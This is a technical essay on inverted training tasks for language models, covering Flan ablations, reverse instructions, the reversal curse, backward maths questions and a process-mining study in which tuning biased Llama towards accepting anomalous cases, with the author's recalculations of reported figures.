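Removing inversion hardly changed performance on held-in tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, it lowered the score by 8.6 points without solved examples in the prompt, more than removing any other ingredient, and by 11.2 points with them. On BIG-Bench Hard, the score fell by 7.8 points without solved examples and 15.1 with them. When the model had to write out its reasoning on the same tasks, its score dropped from 33.9 to 15.7. Longpre and colleagues conclude that inversion is "strongly beneficial" for held-out tasks. In a blog post also titled *The Flan Collection*, Longpre and Roberts (2023) list it among several techniques that take few resources and help models reason about tasks they haven't trained on.

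The pattern across held-in and held-out tasks is consistent with another of their experiments, which trained models on increasingly large random subsets of the collection. Held-in performance peaked at around 200 tasks, while held-out performance kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks. Extra variety mainly helps with new tasks, and inverting existing tasks is an easy way to add it.

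The size of the drop is harder to believe. Longpre and colleagues report one score per cell, with no repeated runs or error bars. Differences of eight points or more are unlikely to come from noise alone, but there are other reasons for caution.

Longpre and colleagues explain in their appendix that the older datasets in the collection already contained inverted tasks, and that they added inversions only to the dialogue, programming and chain-of-thought data. For dialogue, the model had to reconstruct the conversation before a given turn. For programming, it received code and had to write the problem that the code solves. For chain of thought, the templates rearranged the question, answer and explanation, so the model might have to supply the question from the other two. They added three inverted examples for every ten ordinary ones. The ablation therefore seems to have removed only these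 additions and left the older inverted tasks in place.

In that case the effect is far too large to come from added variety alone. Thirty per cent more tasks is about 0.38 of a doubling. If that added 8.6 points on MMLU, each doubling would add almost 23 points, and going from 8 tasks to 1,836 would raise the score by more than the test's full 100 points.

A second experiment in the same study makes the number look even stranger. Longpre and colleagues started from an equally weighted mixture and removed whole data sources one at a time. MMLU fell from 47.3 to 47.1 without dialogue data, to 46.8 without programming data and to 46.8 without chain-of-thought data. Removing an entire source lowered the score by at most half a point, whereas removing only the inverted versions of the same three sources supposedly lowered it by 8.6 points. Removing all three together could do more damage than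 removing each alone, but probably not that much more.

The other ingredients show a similar mismatch. Removing chain of thought lowered performance by 2.8 points in the main ablation and 0.5 in this one. Removing balancing lowered it by 4.9 points in the first and 0.8 in the second. The full model in the main ablation may therefore have had some advantage over all the reduced ones, such as longer training or better-chosen weights, which would inflate every drop in the table. Longpre and colleagues don't describe such a difference, and repeated runs with fixed weights and equal training would show whether there was one. Inversion still improved MMLU more than the other three ingredients did under the same conditions, with no solved examples in the prompt, so the finding that inversion helps is more credible than the size of the effect.

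The 3-billion-parameter Flan model scored 50.3 on MMLU, and the largest OPT-IML model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 49.1. Both were trained with inversion, so something other than inversion explains why the Flan model did as well as one 58 times its size.

Neither MMLU nor BBH tests how a model handles anomalous inputs, because no question in either contains a false premise or deliberately lacks a correct option. Even the BBH task on implausible sentences about sport asks well-formed questions about them. The ablation is evidence that inverted tasks helped a small model from 2023 with unfamiliar tasks, but not that the model would notice an anomaly, such as somebody approving an application before reviewing it.

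### Writing instructions for existing texts

Inversion can also produce the training data itself. A developer takes a text that someone has already written and has a language model write an instruction that the text could be a response to. The new model then trains in the ordinary direction, from instruction to text, so only the model that prepared the data performs the inverted task.

Köksal, Schick and colleagues call this method reverse instructions in *LongForm* (2023). They chose 10,000 web pages and 5,000 Wikipedia passages, grouping the web pages by content and taking one from each group to vary the topics. They then showed each text to a version of GPT-3 and asked, "What kind of instruction could this be the answer to?" For a post praising pizza rolls in macaroni cheese, the model produced "Describe your favorite snack food." Half the instructions were formal, and the others resembled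 chatbot messages or search queries.

The advantage is that people wrote the targets. When a model generates both the instruction and the response, either can be wrong. Köksal and colleagues cite a validity rate of 54 per cent for Self-Instruct, a dataset made that way. In their own data, human raters found 97 of 100 instructions relevant to the text.

To test how much the reverse instructions contributed, they trained LLaMA-7B on different parts of the dataset. Besides the reverse instructions, the dataset contained existing language tasks with long outputs, and question-and-answer texts from Stack Exchange and WikiHow. They scored the generated recipes, stories and long answers with METEOR, which measures how closely the words of a text match a reference.

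| Parts of the dataset | Total examples | Generation | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 5,859 | 13.6 | 35.4 |
| Language tasks, Stack Exchange and WikiHow | 12,739 | 18.6 | 35.0 |
| Language tasks and reverse instructions | 20,859 | 19.9 | 35.5 |
| All three | 27,739 | 19.7 | 35.2 |

Reverse instructions raised the generation score by 6.3 points but barely changed MMLU (+0.1). The Stack Exchange and WikiHow texts added 5.0 points with fewer than half as many examples. When those texts were already in the data, adding reverse instructions raised the generation score by only 1.1. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on long texts, whether the instructions were reconstructed by a model or came from the original page. The test also has no anomalous inputs, so, like the Flan ablation, it doesn't measure how models handle them.

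Relevance to the text is a fairly weak requirement. Köksal and colleagues found that some texts, especially news articles, contain much more than the instruction asks for, which can lead the trained model to give long answers to simple questions. The pizza post also fits its instruction only loosely, since its writer also predicts an early death from a heart attack or mouth burns. The usual loss treats all of this as part of the correct response, along with any factual errors on a web page.

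*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li et al., 2023) adds a filter to remove mismatched pairs. The term "backtranslation" comes from machine translation, where a model translates human-written sentences back into the source language to create new training pairs. The method starts with a small set of human-written instructions and responses. One model trains on these in reverse, estimating $P(x \mid y)$, and writes instructions for texts from the web. Another trains on the same set in the ordinary direction and rates each new pair from 1 to 5. Only pairs rated 5 enter the final training data.

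The resulting model, Humpback, did better on the Alpaca leaderboard at the time than other models that hadn't learned from a stronger model's outputs. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024), which adopts both steps, reports that Li and colleagues' ablations showed that the filter was critical, especially as the dataset grew. Without the filter, adding web text also adds mismatches for the model to imitate.

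The filter may miss some mistakes in the generated instructions, because the model that rates them and the model that wrote them start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same small set of examples. The method also discards every pair with a low rating. Many of these pairs contain an instruction with an unsuitable response, and a developer could instead keep them and label them as negative examples.

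In *Prompt Refinement or Fine-tuning?*, Møller and Aiello (2024) found a different problem when they applied reverse instructions to classification, using social-media texts and similar data. They gave GPT-3.5 a text, the possible labels and the correct one, and had it write a suitable instruction. Some of the instructions gave away the label. If the instruction is to explain why a tweet is ironic and the target is "ironic", the model can copy the answer without reading the tweet. Training then reinforces ignoring the input, which is the behaviour that anomalous examples are supposed to prevent. Møller and Aiello filtered out instructions that revealed the label, repeated the text or had the wrong format, and they concluded that the need for manual checks makes the method less practical.

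They compared the filtered instructions with one fixed, human-written instruction per task, using 23 test tasks. With Llama-2, average accuracy was 0.479 for reverse instructions and 0.354 for fixed ones. With the newer Llama-3, the averages were 0.739 and 0.750, so the advantage disappeared. The Llama-2 results also varied widely by task. Accuracy on irony rose from 0.464 to 0.638, but accuracy on detecting abuse aimed at a person's identity fell from 0.102 to 0.001.

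## When learning one direction helps with the other

An inverted example contains the same pair as the ordinary one, so it isn't obvious what a model could learn from it that it hasn't learned already. The joint probability of an input $x$ and an output $y$ splits into factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

Bayes' rule therefore gives the other conditional to anyone who knows $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$ exactly:

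$$p(x\mid y)=\frac{p(x)\,p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\,p(y\mid x')}$$

In principle, then, the reversed task adds no information. But the calculation requires comparing every candidate $x'$, whereas a language model that simply generates an answer predicts $x$ from $y$ one token at a time, without making that comparison. Training on the ordinary task changes what the model predicts after $x$, but the loss contains no term for what it predicts after $y$, so $p(x\mid y)$ may not improve at all. Under prompt masking, the model doesn't learn $p(x)$ either.

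### Facts that models recall in one direction only

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested this with made-up facts. They had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts appeared only with the name first, thirty only with the description first, and thirty in both orders, so that the models could pick up the pattern. Each fact came in 30 wordings per order. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these texts and then asked about the facts in new words. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, had these accuracies in per cent:

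| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

Given a description, the models gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the dataset. In eleven of twelve runs across four model sizes, the random name was slightly more probable.

Prompt masking can't explain the failure, because the smallest model failed in the same way when Berglund and colleagues left the mask off while tuning their settings. It had learned from both $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$ but still lacked $p(x\mid y)$. Unlike the sentiment of a film review, the description identifies a single item, so the model learns something from the reversed example that it doesn't learn from an unmasked prompt.

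The same thing happened with instructions. Berglund and colleagues trained Llama-1 models on 1,100 question-answer pairs, stated as rules about what to reply. The training data also included the plain question and answer for 1,000 of the pairs, leaving the other 100 for testing. The models answered more than 80 per cent of these held-out questions correctly when the rules put the question first, but less than 7 per cent when the rules put the answer first ("Answer with … when you see …"). In these experiments, seeing some facts in both orders did not teach the models to reverse the rest.

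The evidence is less direct for real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent. Pretraining text probably mentions the parent first less often, and GPT-4's developers may have tuned it not to answer questions about private individuals. The Llama-1 base models, which had no such tuning, showed a similar gap.

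The reversal curse applies to facts that a model has to recall. When "A is B" is in the prompt, GPT-4 easily infers "B is A", so a model with a clerk's case record in its prompt can read it in either direction. The curse would affect a rule that the model learned in training, for instance if it had only read that approval follows review and was then asked what comes before approval.

### Training on text in both directions

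The direct remedy is to supply the missing direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train a model on each text twice, once forwards and once back to front. They point out that the probability of a text of $n$ tokens is the same product either way:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x^t\mid x^1,\dots,x^{t-1})=\prod_{t=n}^{1}p(x^t\mid x^{t+1},\dots,x^n)$$

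Simply reversing the words works badly, because the model then learns to write names as "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". Golovneva and colleagues therefore either keep names whole or cut the text into random segments and reverse only the order of the segments. They fine-tuned a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters on made-up facts and asked for each fact in the direction that the original text lacked. Accuracy in per cent was:

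| Fine-tuning text | Name from description | Description from name |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Both ways, names kept whole | 89.7 | 6.0 |
| Both ways, random segments of up to 25 tokens | 99.0 | 70.0 |

Reversing text while keeping only the names whole leaves the descriptions scrambled, which would explain why it helps only with names. Recovering a name also requires a specific enough clue. In a test with 100,000 invented biographies, reverse-trained models could recover a person's full name about 99 per cent of the time from all six biographical details, but almost never from the birth date alone. Several people may share a birth date, which would limit the score but not explain why it was near zero. Golovneva and colleagues think that the model ties the name to all the details jointly, so it can't retrieve the name from just one.

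They also pretrained models of 1.4 billion parameters to compare the effects of reversed text and additional new text. One model was trained on a trillion tokens forwards, one on two trillion forwards, and others on one trillion in both directions. On nine standard tests, the first model averaged 47.5, the second 49.4 and the best reversed version 48.8, so reversed text improved general ability less than new text did. Even the reversed version's advantage over the first model could have come from having twice as many training updates. Training a model twice on the same trillion tokens forwards would have tested this. However, direction mattered more than the amount of text on questions that give the parent and ask for the celebrity. The best reversed version found the answer within ten attempts 10.4 per cent of the time, against 3.2 and 3.9 per cent for the two forward models.

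Later researchers mostly agree that the training objective is a large part of the cause. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 per cent accuracy on reversed facts for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, and 0 per cent for Llama. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared several training objectives on four benchmarks and found that reversal works only when training explicitly makes the model predict the source entity, here the name. They found little sign that successful models store one fact usable in both directions, and the two directions looked more like separate entries.

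Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, are more optimistic about ordinary left-to-right models. Their data recipe raised a one-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversal tasks from near zero to 50 per cent, and they see it as a way to make models learn rules rather than single facts. Half of the reversals still failed, and given Coda-Forno and colleagues' result, correct answers alone are weak evidence that a model has learned a rule. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) looks for the cause in how transformers link concepts and proposes an architecture meant to overcome the problem. Someone tuning an existing model can't change its architecture, but can add reversed examples of the facts that matter.

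### Backward questions in mathematics

Reversing a maths problem usually means hiding one of the given numbers, supplying the answer and asking for the hidden number, rather than asking the model to reconstruct the whole question. In an example from *MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), James buys 5 packs of beef at 4 pounds each and $5.50 a pound, and pays $110. The backward question replaces the 5 with $x$, states the $110 and asks for $x$. The training task itself isn't reversed, because the model still learns to produce a worked solution from a question.

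Yu and colleagues built two kinds of backward question. One rewrites the answer as a statement ("He paid 110"), and the other keeps the original question and adds its answer at the end. GPT-3.5 wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept those that reached the right number. The backward questions, rephrased questions and extra solutions to the original questions made up a dataset of 395,000 examples.

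Adding backward questions to the other types raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 60.6 to 64.4 per cent, but it also enlarged the GSM8K training data from 160,000 to 240,000 examples. A better-controlled comparison starts from 80,000 examples with varied solutions, where accuracy was 59.6 per cent, and adds 20,000 examples of one type. More solutions added 0.1 points and rephrased questions 0.4, while the two kinds of backward question added 2.3 and 2.6, or about 30 more correct answers on a test of 1,319 questions. Chance may account for some of this gain, since the standard error of a single score near 60 per cent is about 1.3 points, but the gain appeared with both kinds. Rephrased questions are the fairer comparison because they were also a new type, whereas the model already had 80,000 examples with varied solutions.

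Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners*, extended the idea beyond mathematics with a method called RevThink. A teacher model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, takes each question $Q$ and writes a solution $R_f$, a backward question $Q_b$ and a solution $R_b$ to the backward question. A smaller student model then trains on three tasks at once:

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac{1}{3}\big[\ell(Q\to R_f)+\ell(Q\to Q_b)+\ell(Q_b\to R_b)\big]$$

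Each $\ell$ is the usual cross-entropy loss on the text after the arrow. At test time the student only answers ordinary questions. These are its average scores on eight datasets of common sense, mathematics, logic and similar tasks:

| Training data | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.6 | 46.8 |
| One teacher solution per question | 56.1 | 54.7 |
| Rephrased questions | 55.4 | 53.2 |
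| New questions | 56.6 | 54.3 |
| A further solution per question | 57.5 | 56.7 |
| RevThink | 63.2 | 61.2 |

RevThink's training data had only slightly more tokens than the data with further solutions, so extra text probably doesn't explain its lead. But the lead varies across datasets. With Mistral, nearly half of it comes from one set of questions about dates, where the model scored 70.4 with RevThink and 49.1 with further solutions. With Gemma, more than half comes from word problems about tables. On the two mathematics datasets, scores with RevThink ranged from 0.2 points below those with further solutions to 1.8 points above.

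In the ablations, the backward material helped only as a supplement to ordinary solutions. Students trained only to answer backward questions ($Q_b\to R_b$) did worst, sometimes worse than before training. Learning to write the backward question as well as the ordinary solution helped, and training on all three tasks worked best. Even with practice, students remained poor at backward questions. On a reversed version of GSM8K, RevThink training gave a score of 32.1 per cent and training on further solutions gave 29.0, while both RevThink students scored between 57 and 61 on the ordinary version.

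Before training, the teacher also checks whether the answer to the backward question matches what the original question said, and Chen and colleagues discard the pairs that fail. Without this filter, scores fell by 0.9 to 2.3 points on three datasets. The largest drop was on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the full method scored 71.0 there in one comparison and 73.4 in another, so the filter's effect is hard to separate from variation between runs. The teacher's prompts also contain a mistake, since one worked example concludes that a chief executive must earn less than a shop assistant who envies the executive's pay.

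The filter can miss backward questions that have no single answer, as one of the examples of a failed check shows. The original problem gives $(x+2)(x-3)=14$ and asks for the sum of the possible values of $x$, which is 1. The backward question replaces 14 with $Y$, states that the sum is 1 and asks for $Y$. The filter rejects the answer 0 because the original number was 14. It would have accepted 14, even though the roots add up to 1 whatever $Y$ is.

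In many number theory problems, the answer doesn't determine the question. For example, 10, 17 and 24 all leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Chen and colleagues found no significant gain in number theory over training on one teacher solution, while prealgebra, precalculus and counting improved most. They suggest that number theory problems are harder to invert.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, argue that RevThink's backward reasoning can't add knowledge and only regularises the reasoning the student already has. They also object that keeping only examples the teacher got right may remove the hard cases. Their own method teaches the model both directions, then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train it to choose between them for each problem. They expect backward reasoning to help when a problem has a clear goal and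 reversible steps, but found only 171 such problems in three mathematics test sets.

### Chemical names and structures

In chemistry, the mapping between SMILES strings and IUPAC names is close to one-to-one. A SMILES string represents a molecule's structure as a line of characters, such as "CCO" for ethanol, and an IUPAC name describes the same structure in words. Fauber (2024), in *Pretrained Generative Language Models as General Learning Frameworks for Sequence-Based Tasks*, trained small OPT models to turn strings into names. The dataset had one string and one name for each molecule, with no duplicates. After training on a million examples, a model with 1.3 billion parameters produced the exact name 71 per cent of the time.

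The inverse task, from name to string, was easier. Fauber attributes this to the smaller set of characters in the strings, 36 compared with 55 in the names. Another possible reason is that chemists may accept several names for one complex molecule, but the test gave exact-match credit only for the name in the dataset.

Fauber also tested how inverted examples affect the original task of naming molecules, by training a model with 125 million parameters on the same million pairs with 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of them inverted. The more pairs he inverted, the worse the model became at naming molecules, and with all of them inverted it couldn't name them at all. A million inverted pairs had taught the model nothing measurable about the original task, even though each string had only one name in the data.

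The intermediate results are harder to interpret because the inverted examples replaced ordinary ones. At 50 per cent inverted, the model had half as many examples of the tested task, and Fauber's other experiments show that fewer examples lower the score. He didn't train a model on 500,000 ordinary examples alone, so we can't tell from his results whether the inverted half helped, hurt or made no difference. The Flan Collection kept its ordinary examples in both conditions, and removing the inverted tasks lowered scores on unfamiliar tests.

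### A single answer and a way to check it

Reversal is most promising when the reversed question has a single answer. The made-up facts meet this condition because each description refers to only one person, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) notes. When several answers are equally good, such as when a model must guess the question behind a trivia answer, even a perfect model can be expected to match the dataset's choice only some of the time.

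A question can also have only one answer in one direction but several in the other. If the clerk's review can end in approval or rejection, "What comes just before approval?" has one answer, but "What comes just after review?" has two.

The builder also needs a way to check the reversed pair. In the beef problem, putting 5 back in place of $x$ gives $110 again. In chemistry, rule-based software can translate in both directions, so a builder can convert a generated name back into a structure and compare it with the original. For office procedures, a builder could check against a written set of rules. StrategyQA has no independent test like these, so RevThink relies on the judgement of the model that wrote the examples.

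Finally, the builder has to choose the right inverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) writes a fact as $A\,R\,B$ and its reversal as $B\,R^{-1}A$, where $R^{-1}$ is the inverse of the relation $R$. If Tom is Mary's son, Mary is Tom's mother, not his son. For the clerk, the correct reversal of "review comes before approval" is "approval comes after review". Swapping the two steps but keeping "before" gives "approval comes before review". A model trained on such examples would learn to accept the anomaly it should report.

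## Asking the model for the invalid case

In negative objective inversion, the builder deliberately creates an anomaly by asking the model for a step that would be wrong, whereas swapping two steps but keeping the word "before" creates one by accident. Pyrih and colleagues used this technique in a dataset about business processes, in a study they presented at the International Conference on Process Mining in Montevideo in October 2025. Their anomaly detection results improved for one model and worsened for another.

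### Five tasks and their inversions

The underlying data comes from Rebmann, Schmidt and colleagues' *On the Potential of Large Language Models to Solve Semantics-Aware Process Mining Tasks* (2025). They took 15,857 English diagrams from SAP-SAM, a public collection of business process models, and listed the sequences of steps each diagram allows. They built five tasks from these sequences, which the model has to solve using only the names of the steps.

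Two of the tasks are anomaly detection, one on pairs of steps and one on whole cases. In a third, the model predicts the next step of an unfinished case. The remaining two are called discovery, because the model receives only an unordered list of steps and must work out the process. In one, it lists every pair of steps where one can directly follow the other, which gives a directly-follows graph. In the other, it builds a process tree, which combines steps using operators for sequence, choice, parallel work and loops. For the clerk, the tree would be a sequence of "register", then "review", then a choice between "approve" and "reject".

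| Task | Ordinary request | Positive inversion | Negative inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of steps | May "approve" come before "review"? | Choose a step that may follow "review". | Choose a step that would be invalid after "approve". |
| Whole cases | Is "register, approve, review" valid? | Identify steps that are compatible. | Identify steps that are incompatible. |
| Next step | What comes after "register, review"? | Which steps could have led to "approve"? | "Register, approve" lacks a step. Which one? |
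| Directly-follows graph | List the pairs that can follow each other directly. | None | Find the violations in this flawed graph. |
| Process tree | Arrange the steps in a tree. | None | None |

For the two anomaly tasks, a pair's existing label determines whether its inversion is a request for a valid pair or an anomalous one. For the next-step task, Pyrih and colleagues choose between the two directions at random. The usual mix is 80 per cent ordinary requests, 10 per cent positive inversions and 10 per cent negative ones. The graph task has 20 per cent negative inversions and no positive ones, and the tree task has no inversions. Each original item becomes a single training example, so an inversion replaces an ordinary example instead of adding to the data.

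Only the negative inversions for anomaly detection require the model to give steps that don't belong together. In the next-step version, the model has to repair a case, and in the graph version, it has to find faults. Both prompts state that something is wrong, so the model never has to decide whether there is a fault.

The anomalies are artificial. Rebmann and colleagues swapped two random steps in about half of the sequences, and tried again if the diagram allowed the result. For pairs, they randomly chose orders that the diagram doesn't allow. At least half of the diagrams allow only one sequence, so any change of order in them counts as an anomaly, even if an office could sensibly work either way. Rebmann and colleagues point out that packaging and invoicing might happen at the same time. Some of the anomalies in the test are therefore probably harmless. The swaps also never remove a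 step, so the test for whole cases doesn't include errors such as an application that nobody reviewed.

### What an inverted request can teach

An item in the pair task consists of two steps, $a$ and $b$, and a verdict. The ordinary task asks for the verdict. The negative inversion gives $a$ and the verdict "invalid" and asks for $b$. If the model bases both answers on the same judgement, Bayes' rule connects them:

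$$P(b\mid a,\text{invalid})=\frac{P(\text{invalid}\mid a,b)\,P(b\mid a)}{\sum_{b'}P(\text{invalid}\mid a,b')\,P(b'\mid a)}$$

Suppose the first step is "approve" and the candidates for the second are "register", "review" and "archive". The model assigns all three the same prior probability, and their probabilities of being invalid are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Asked for an invalid step, it answers "register" 45 per cent of the time, "review" 45 per cent and "archive" 10 per cent.

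If tuning makes the model lenient and divides all three probabilities by ten, the model calls every order valid, including approval before review. But its answers to the negative inversion stay at 45, 45 and 10 per cent, because the common factor cancels. The loss on negative inversions therefore does not change, so training on them would not correct this label bias.

For a model that leans towards "valid", positive inversions, which give it practice at naming valid steps, should help more. Before the change, the model chooses "archive" as a valid step 80 per cent of the time. Afterwards it rates all three steps as almost equally valid and chooses "archive" only 35 per cent of the time, which raises the loss. Practice at naming invalid steps would counter a lean towards "invalid".

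This assumes that the model uses the same judgement for both kinds of answer. The experiments on reversed facts suggest that a model may learn the two requests separately, and it may also learn to produce invalid steps only when asked for them. In that case neither inversion would affect the verdicts.

### Training on two groups and testing on the third

Pyrih and colleagues sorted the tasks into anomaly detection, prediction and discovery. They trained on two groups and tested on the third, holding out each group in turn. They used two models from 2024, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral Large 2 (123 billion). The models' developers had already tuned them on general instructions, so "before tuning" below means before any special training on processes.

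The share of inversions varied with the held-out group:

| Held-out group | Training examples | Positive inversions | Negative inversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | 61,160 | 7.9% | 14.9% |
| Prediction | 91,160 | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| Discovery | 120,000 | 15.0% | 5.0% |

*Enhancing Process Mining with LLMs by Applying Instruction Tuning* (Pyrih, 2025), a master's thesis that covers the same Llama runs, gives one reason for the variation. To keep the test tasks unfamiliar, Pyrih removed training templates whose answers looked like those of the held-out group. For example, the request to name a step that may follow another was too close to next-step prediction. When anomaly detection was held out, this rule would also have excluded any template with a "True" or "False" answer.

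The results are macro F1 for the first three tasks and fitness for the other two. Fitness is the share of relations between steps on which the model's process agrees with the correct one. The last column gives the best score from smaller models that Rebmann and colleagues trained on each task itself. They tested those models before Pyrih and colleagues removed duplicates from the test data.

| Test task | Llama before | Llama after | Mistral before | Mistral after | Trained on the task |
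|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies in pairs | 0.594 | 0.562 | 0.421 | 0.679 | 0.88 |
| Anomalies in whole cases | 0.558 | 0.480 | 0.347 | 0.620 | 0.79 |
| Next step | 0.525 | 0.651 | 0.624 | 0.868 | 0.69 |
| Directly-follows graph | 0.630 | 0.714 | 0.658 | 0.770 | 0.81 |
| Process tree | 0.621 | 0.697 | 0.649 | 0.763 | 0.84 |

Tuning improved prediction and discovery in both models. Mistral also improved greatly on anomaly detection, but Llama got worse. The test for whole cases has 9,106 examples, so Llama's drop of 0.078 is too large to come from the choice of test cases alone, although each result comes from a single training run.

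One of Llama's new mistakes closely resembles the clerk's. The case begins with "Approve application", followed by "Apply for trip", the bookings and the filing of the documents. Llama correctly classified this case as invalid before tuning, but as valid afterwards.

### How often Llama missed an anomaly

Pyrih and colleagues report that the tuned Llama answered "True", meaning valid, for 89.1 per cent of the whole cases, although only half were valid. This figure and the macro F1 of 0.480 are enough to calculate how often the model accepted invalid cases and how often it rejected valid ones.

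Let $v$ be the share of valid cases that Llama accepted and $c$ the share of anomalous cases that it caught. As the classes are equally large, the share of "valid" answers is $(v+1-c)/2=0.891$, so $v-c=0.782$. Each class's F1 can also be written as twice its correct answers divided by the sum of the answers given for it and the cases in it. With each class counted as 1, Llama gave 1.782 "valid" answers and 0.218 "invalid" ones. Averaging the two F1 scores gives

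$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2v}{2.782}+\frac{2c}{1.218}\right)=0.480$$

Substituting $v=c+0.782$ gives $c\approx0.17$ and $v\approx0.95$. Llama accepted 95 per cent of the valid cases but caught only 17 per cent of the anomalous ones. It accepted about 3,800 of the 4,553 anomalous cases in the test as valid. Pyrih reports the same percentages directly.

These figures also show that the tuned model got about 56 per cent of the cases right. For an evenly split test with two possible answers, accuracy $A$ and macro F1 $F$ are related by

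$$A=F+d^2(1-F)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the share of "valid" answers and one half. Accuracy can therefore never be lower than macro F1. The untuned Llama, with a macro F1 of 0.558, must have had an accuracy of at least 55.8 per cent, so tuning brought almost no gain in accuracy and possibly a loss. The whole drop in macro F1 could come from more lopsided answers. (This assumes that every answer was scored as "True" or "False". The untuned Llama often returned ambiguous or irrelevant text, which makes its score harder to interpret.)

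The tuned model could still recognise some anomalous cases, since it was right about 77 per cent of the time when it answered "invalid". One can estimate its accuracy without the bias by treating its leanings towards "valid" as two bell curves of equal width, one for valid cases and one for anomalous cases. Given the two error rates above, moving the cut-off to the midpoint between the curves would raise accuracy to about 63 per cent. This rough estimate suggests a different explanation from that of Pyrih and colleagues, who suspect that tuning overwrote some of what Llama knew about anomalies. Some of that knowledge may have remained but been masked by a much stronger tendency to answer "True".

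The results for pairs, however, suggest that Llama did lose some ability. After tuning, it accepted 68 per cent of the valid pairs and caught 46 per cent of the anomalous ones, for an accuracy of 57 per cent. By the same formula, its accuracy before tuning was at least 59 per cent. The bias was much weaker here, as 61 per cent of its answers were "True".

Longer cases were harder. Llama's macro F1 was 0.58 for cases with two to four steps, 0.45 for five to seven and 0.40 for eight to ten. The last score is close to the 0.333 that a constant answer would get. A random swap reverses more than half of the pairs on average in a case of three steps, but only about 18 per cent in a case of eight. A model that classifies a case by its overall pattern is therefore more likely to mistake a long anomalous case for a normal one.

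### Mistral's low starting point

Mistral's macro F1 for whole cases rose by 0.273 from 0.347, which is barely above the score for a constant answer. Unless Mistral initially did worse than chance, the formula implies that it had either given the same answer to at least 98 per cent of the cases or given many unusable answers. Either way, the starting score is weak evidence of how well it could distinguish valid cases from anomalous ones.

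Mistral still improved with tuning. If all of the answers were usable, its accuracy rose from at most 51 per cent to at least 62 per cent. Its accuracy on pairs also rose by at least 11 points. Mistral evidently became better at telling the two kinds of case apart, and it also repeated one answer less often.

Pyrih and colleagues attribute Llama's decline to label bias and think that Mistral could compensate for it because it is larger. Pyrih also tried a model with 8 billion parameters, and its failure to generalise to the held-out tasks fits this explanation. But Mistral differs from Llama in more than size. Because of memory limits, Pyrih and colleagues trained Mistral in batches of 16 examples for this test, compared with 32 for Llama, so it would have received twice as many updates over the same number of passes through the data. The two models also came from different companies and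 had different training data.

Model size matters less when the training data includes the task itself. Rebmann and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small model that classifies text rather than writing it, on labelled cases and pairs. It scored 0.77 on whole cases and 0.85 on pairs, well above the tuned Mistral. Labelled examples of valid and invalid cases were far more useful than the related tasks and inversions used to tune Llama and Mistral.

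### Where the bias came from

Label bias often comes from training data in which one answer is much more common than the other. That can't easily explain the tuned Llama's bias, because its training should have contained no "True" or "False" answers. Pyrih and colleagues warn that tuning doesn't remove label bias unless the builder manages it in the dataset and the wording of the tasks, but they don't say where the bias comes from.

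The model may have learned to assume that its input is valid. In the ordinary next-step examples, every unfinished case is valid and the right answer continues it. The discovery examples also ask for correct processes. If so, this is the brittleness described earlier, and including 14.9 per cent negative inversions did not prevent it. The prompts for those inversions mentioned the fault, so the model got no practice at finding one without being told about it.

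Llama may also have come to prefer the word "True". In the wordings that Pyrih and colleagues quote, "True" always means valid, so a bias towards "True" would look the same in the results as a bias towards "valid". Rebmann and colleagues had used "true" for anomalous. Testing the tuned model on the same cases with the question reversed would separate the two explanations. The model would still accept almost everything if it were biased towards "valid", but would flag almost everything if it were biased towards "True".

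Pyrih found that adding two or six solved examples to the prompt at test time didn't improve performance and sometimes reduced it, because the model often repeated the examples instead of answering.

### How unfamiliar the test was

The tests for anomaly detection and prediction were less strict than they appear. Pyrih and colleagues say they trained on the training portion of each task and set aside separate process diagrams for testing. But whenever they trained on a discovery task, they used all 15,580 examples in its dataset. The thesis confirms that Pyrih combined the training, validation and test portions to get more data.

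As a result, the models had trained on the correct graph and tree for nearly every process in the collection, including those behind the test cases. Their training had included the right order of the steps, though not the task of judging whether a case was valid. This makes it more surprising that Llama, after three passes through these graphs and trees, still accepted 83 per cent of the cases that violated them.

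Memory of the graphs could also explain part of Mistral's success. After tuning, Mistral scored 0.868 on next-step prediction, while the best model trained on that task scored 0.69. Pyrih and colleagues write that the task-specific models are consistently better, but this result is a clear exception. Those models had to predict steps for unfamiliar processes, while Mistral had already seen the graphs. Mistral was also more than 15 times as large, so memory may not be the only reason for its higher score.

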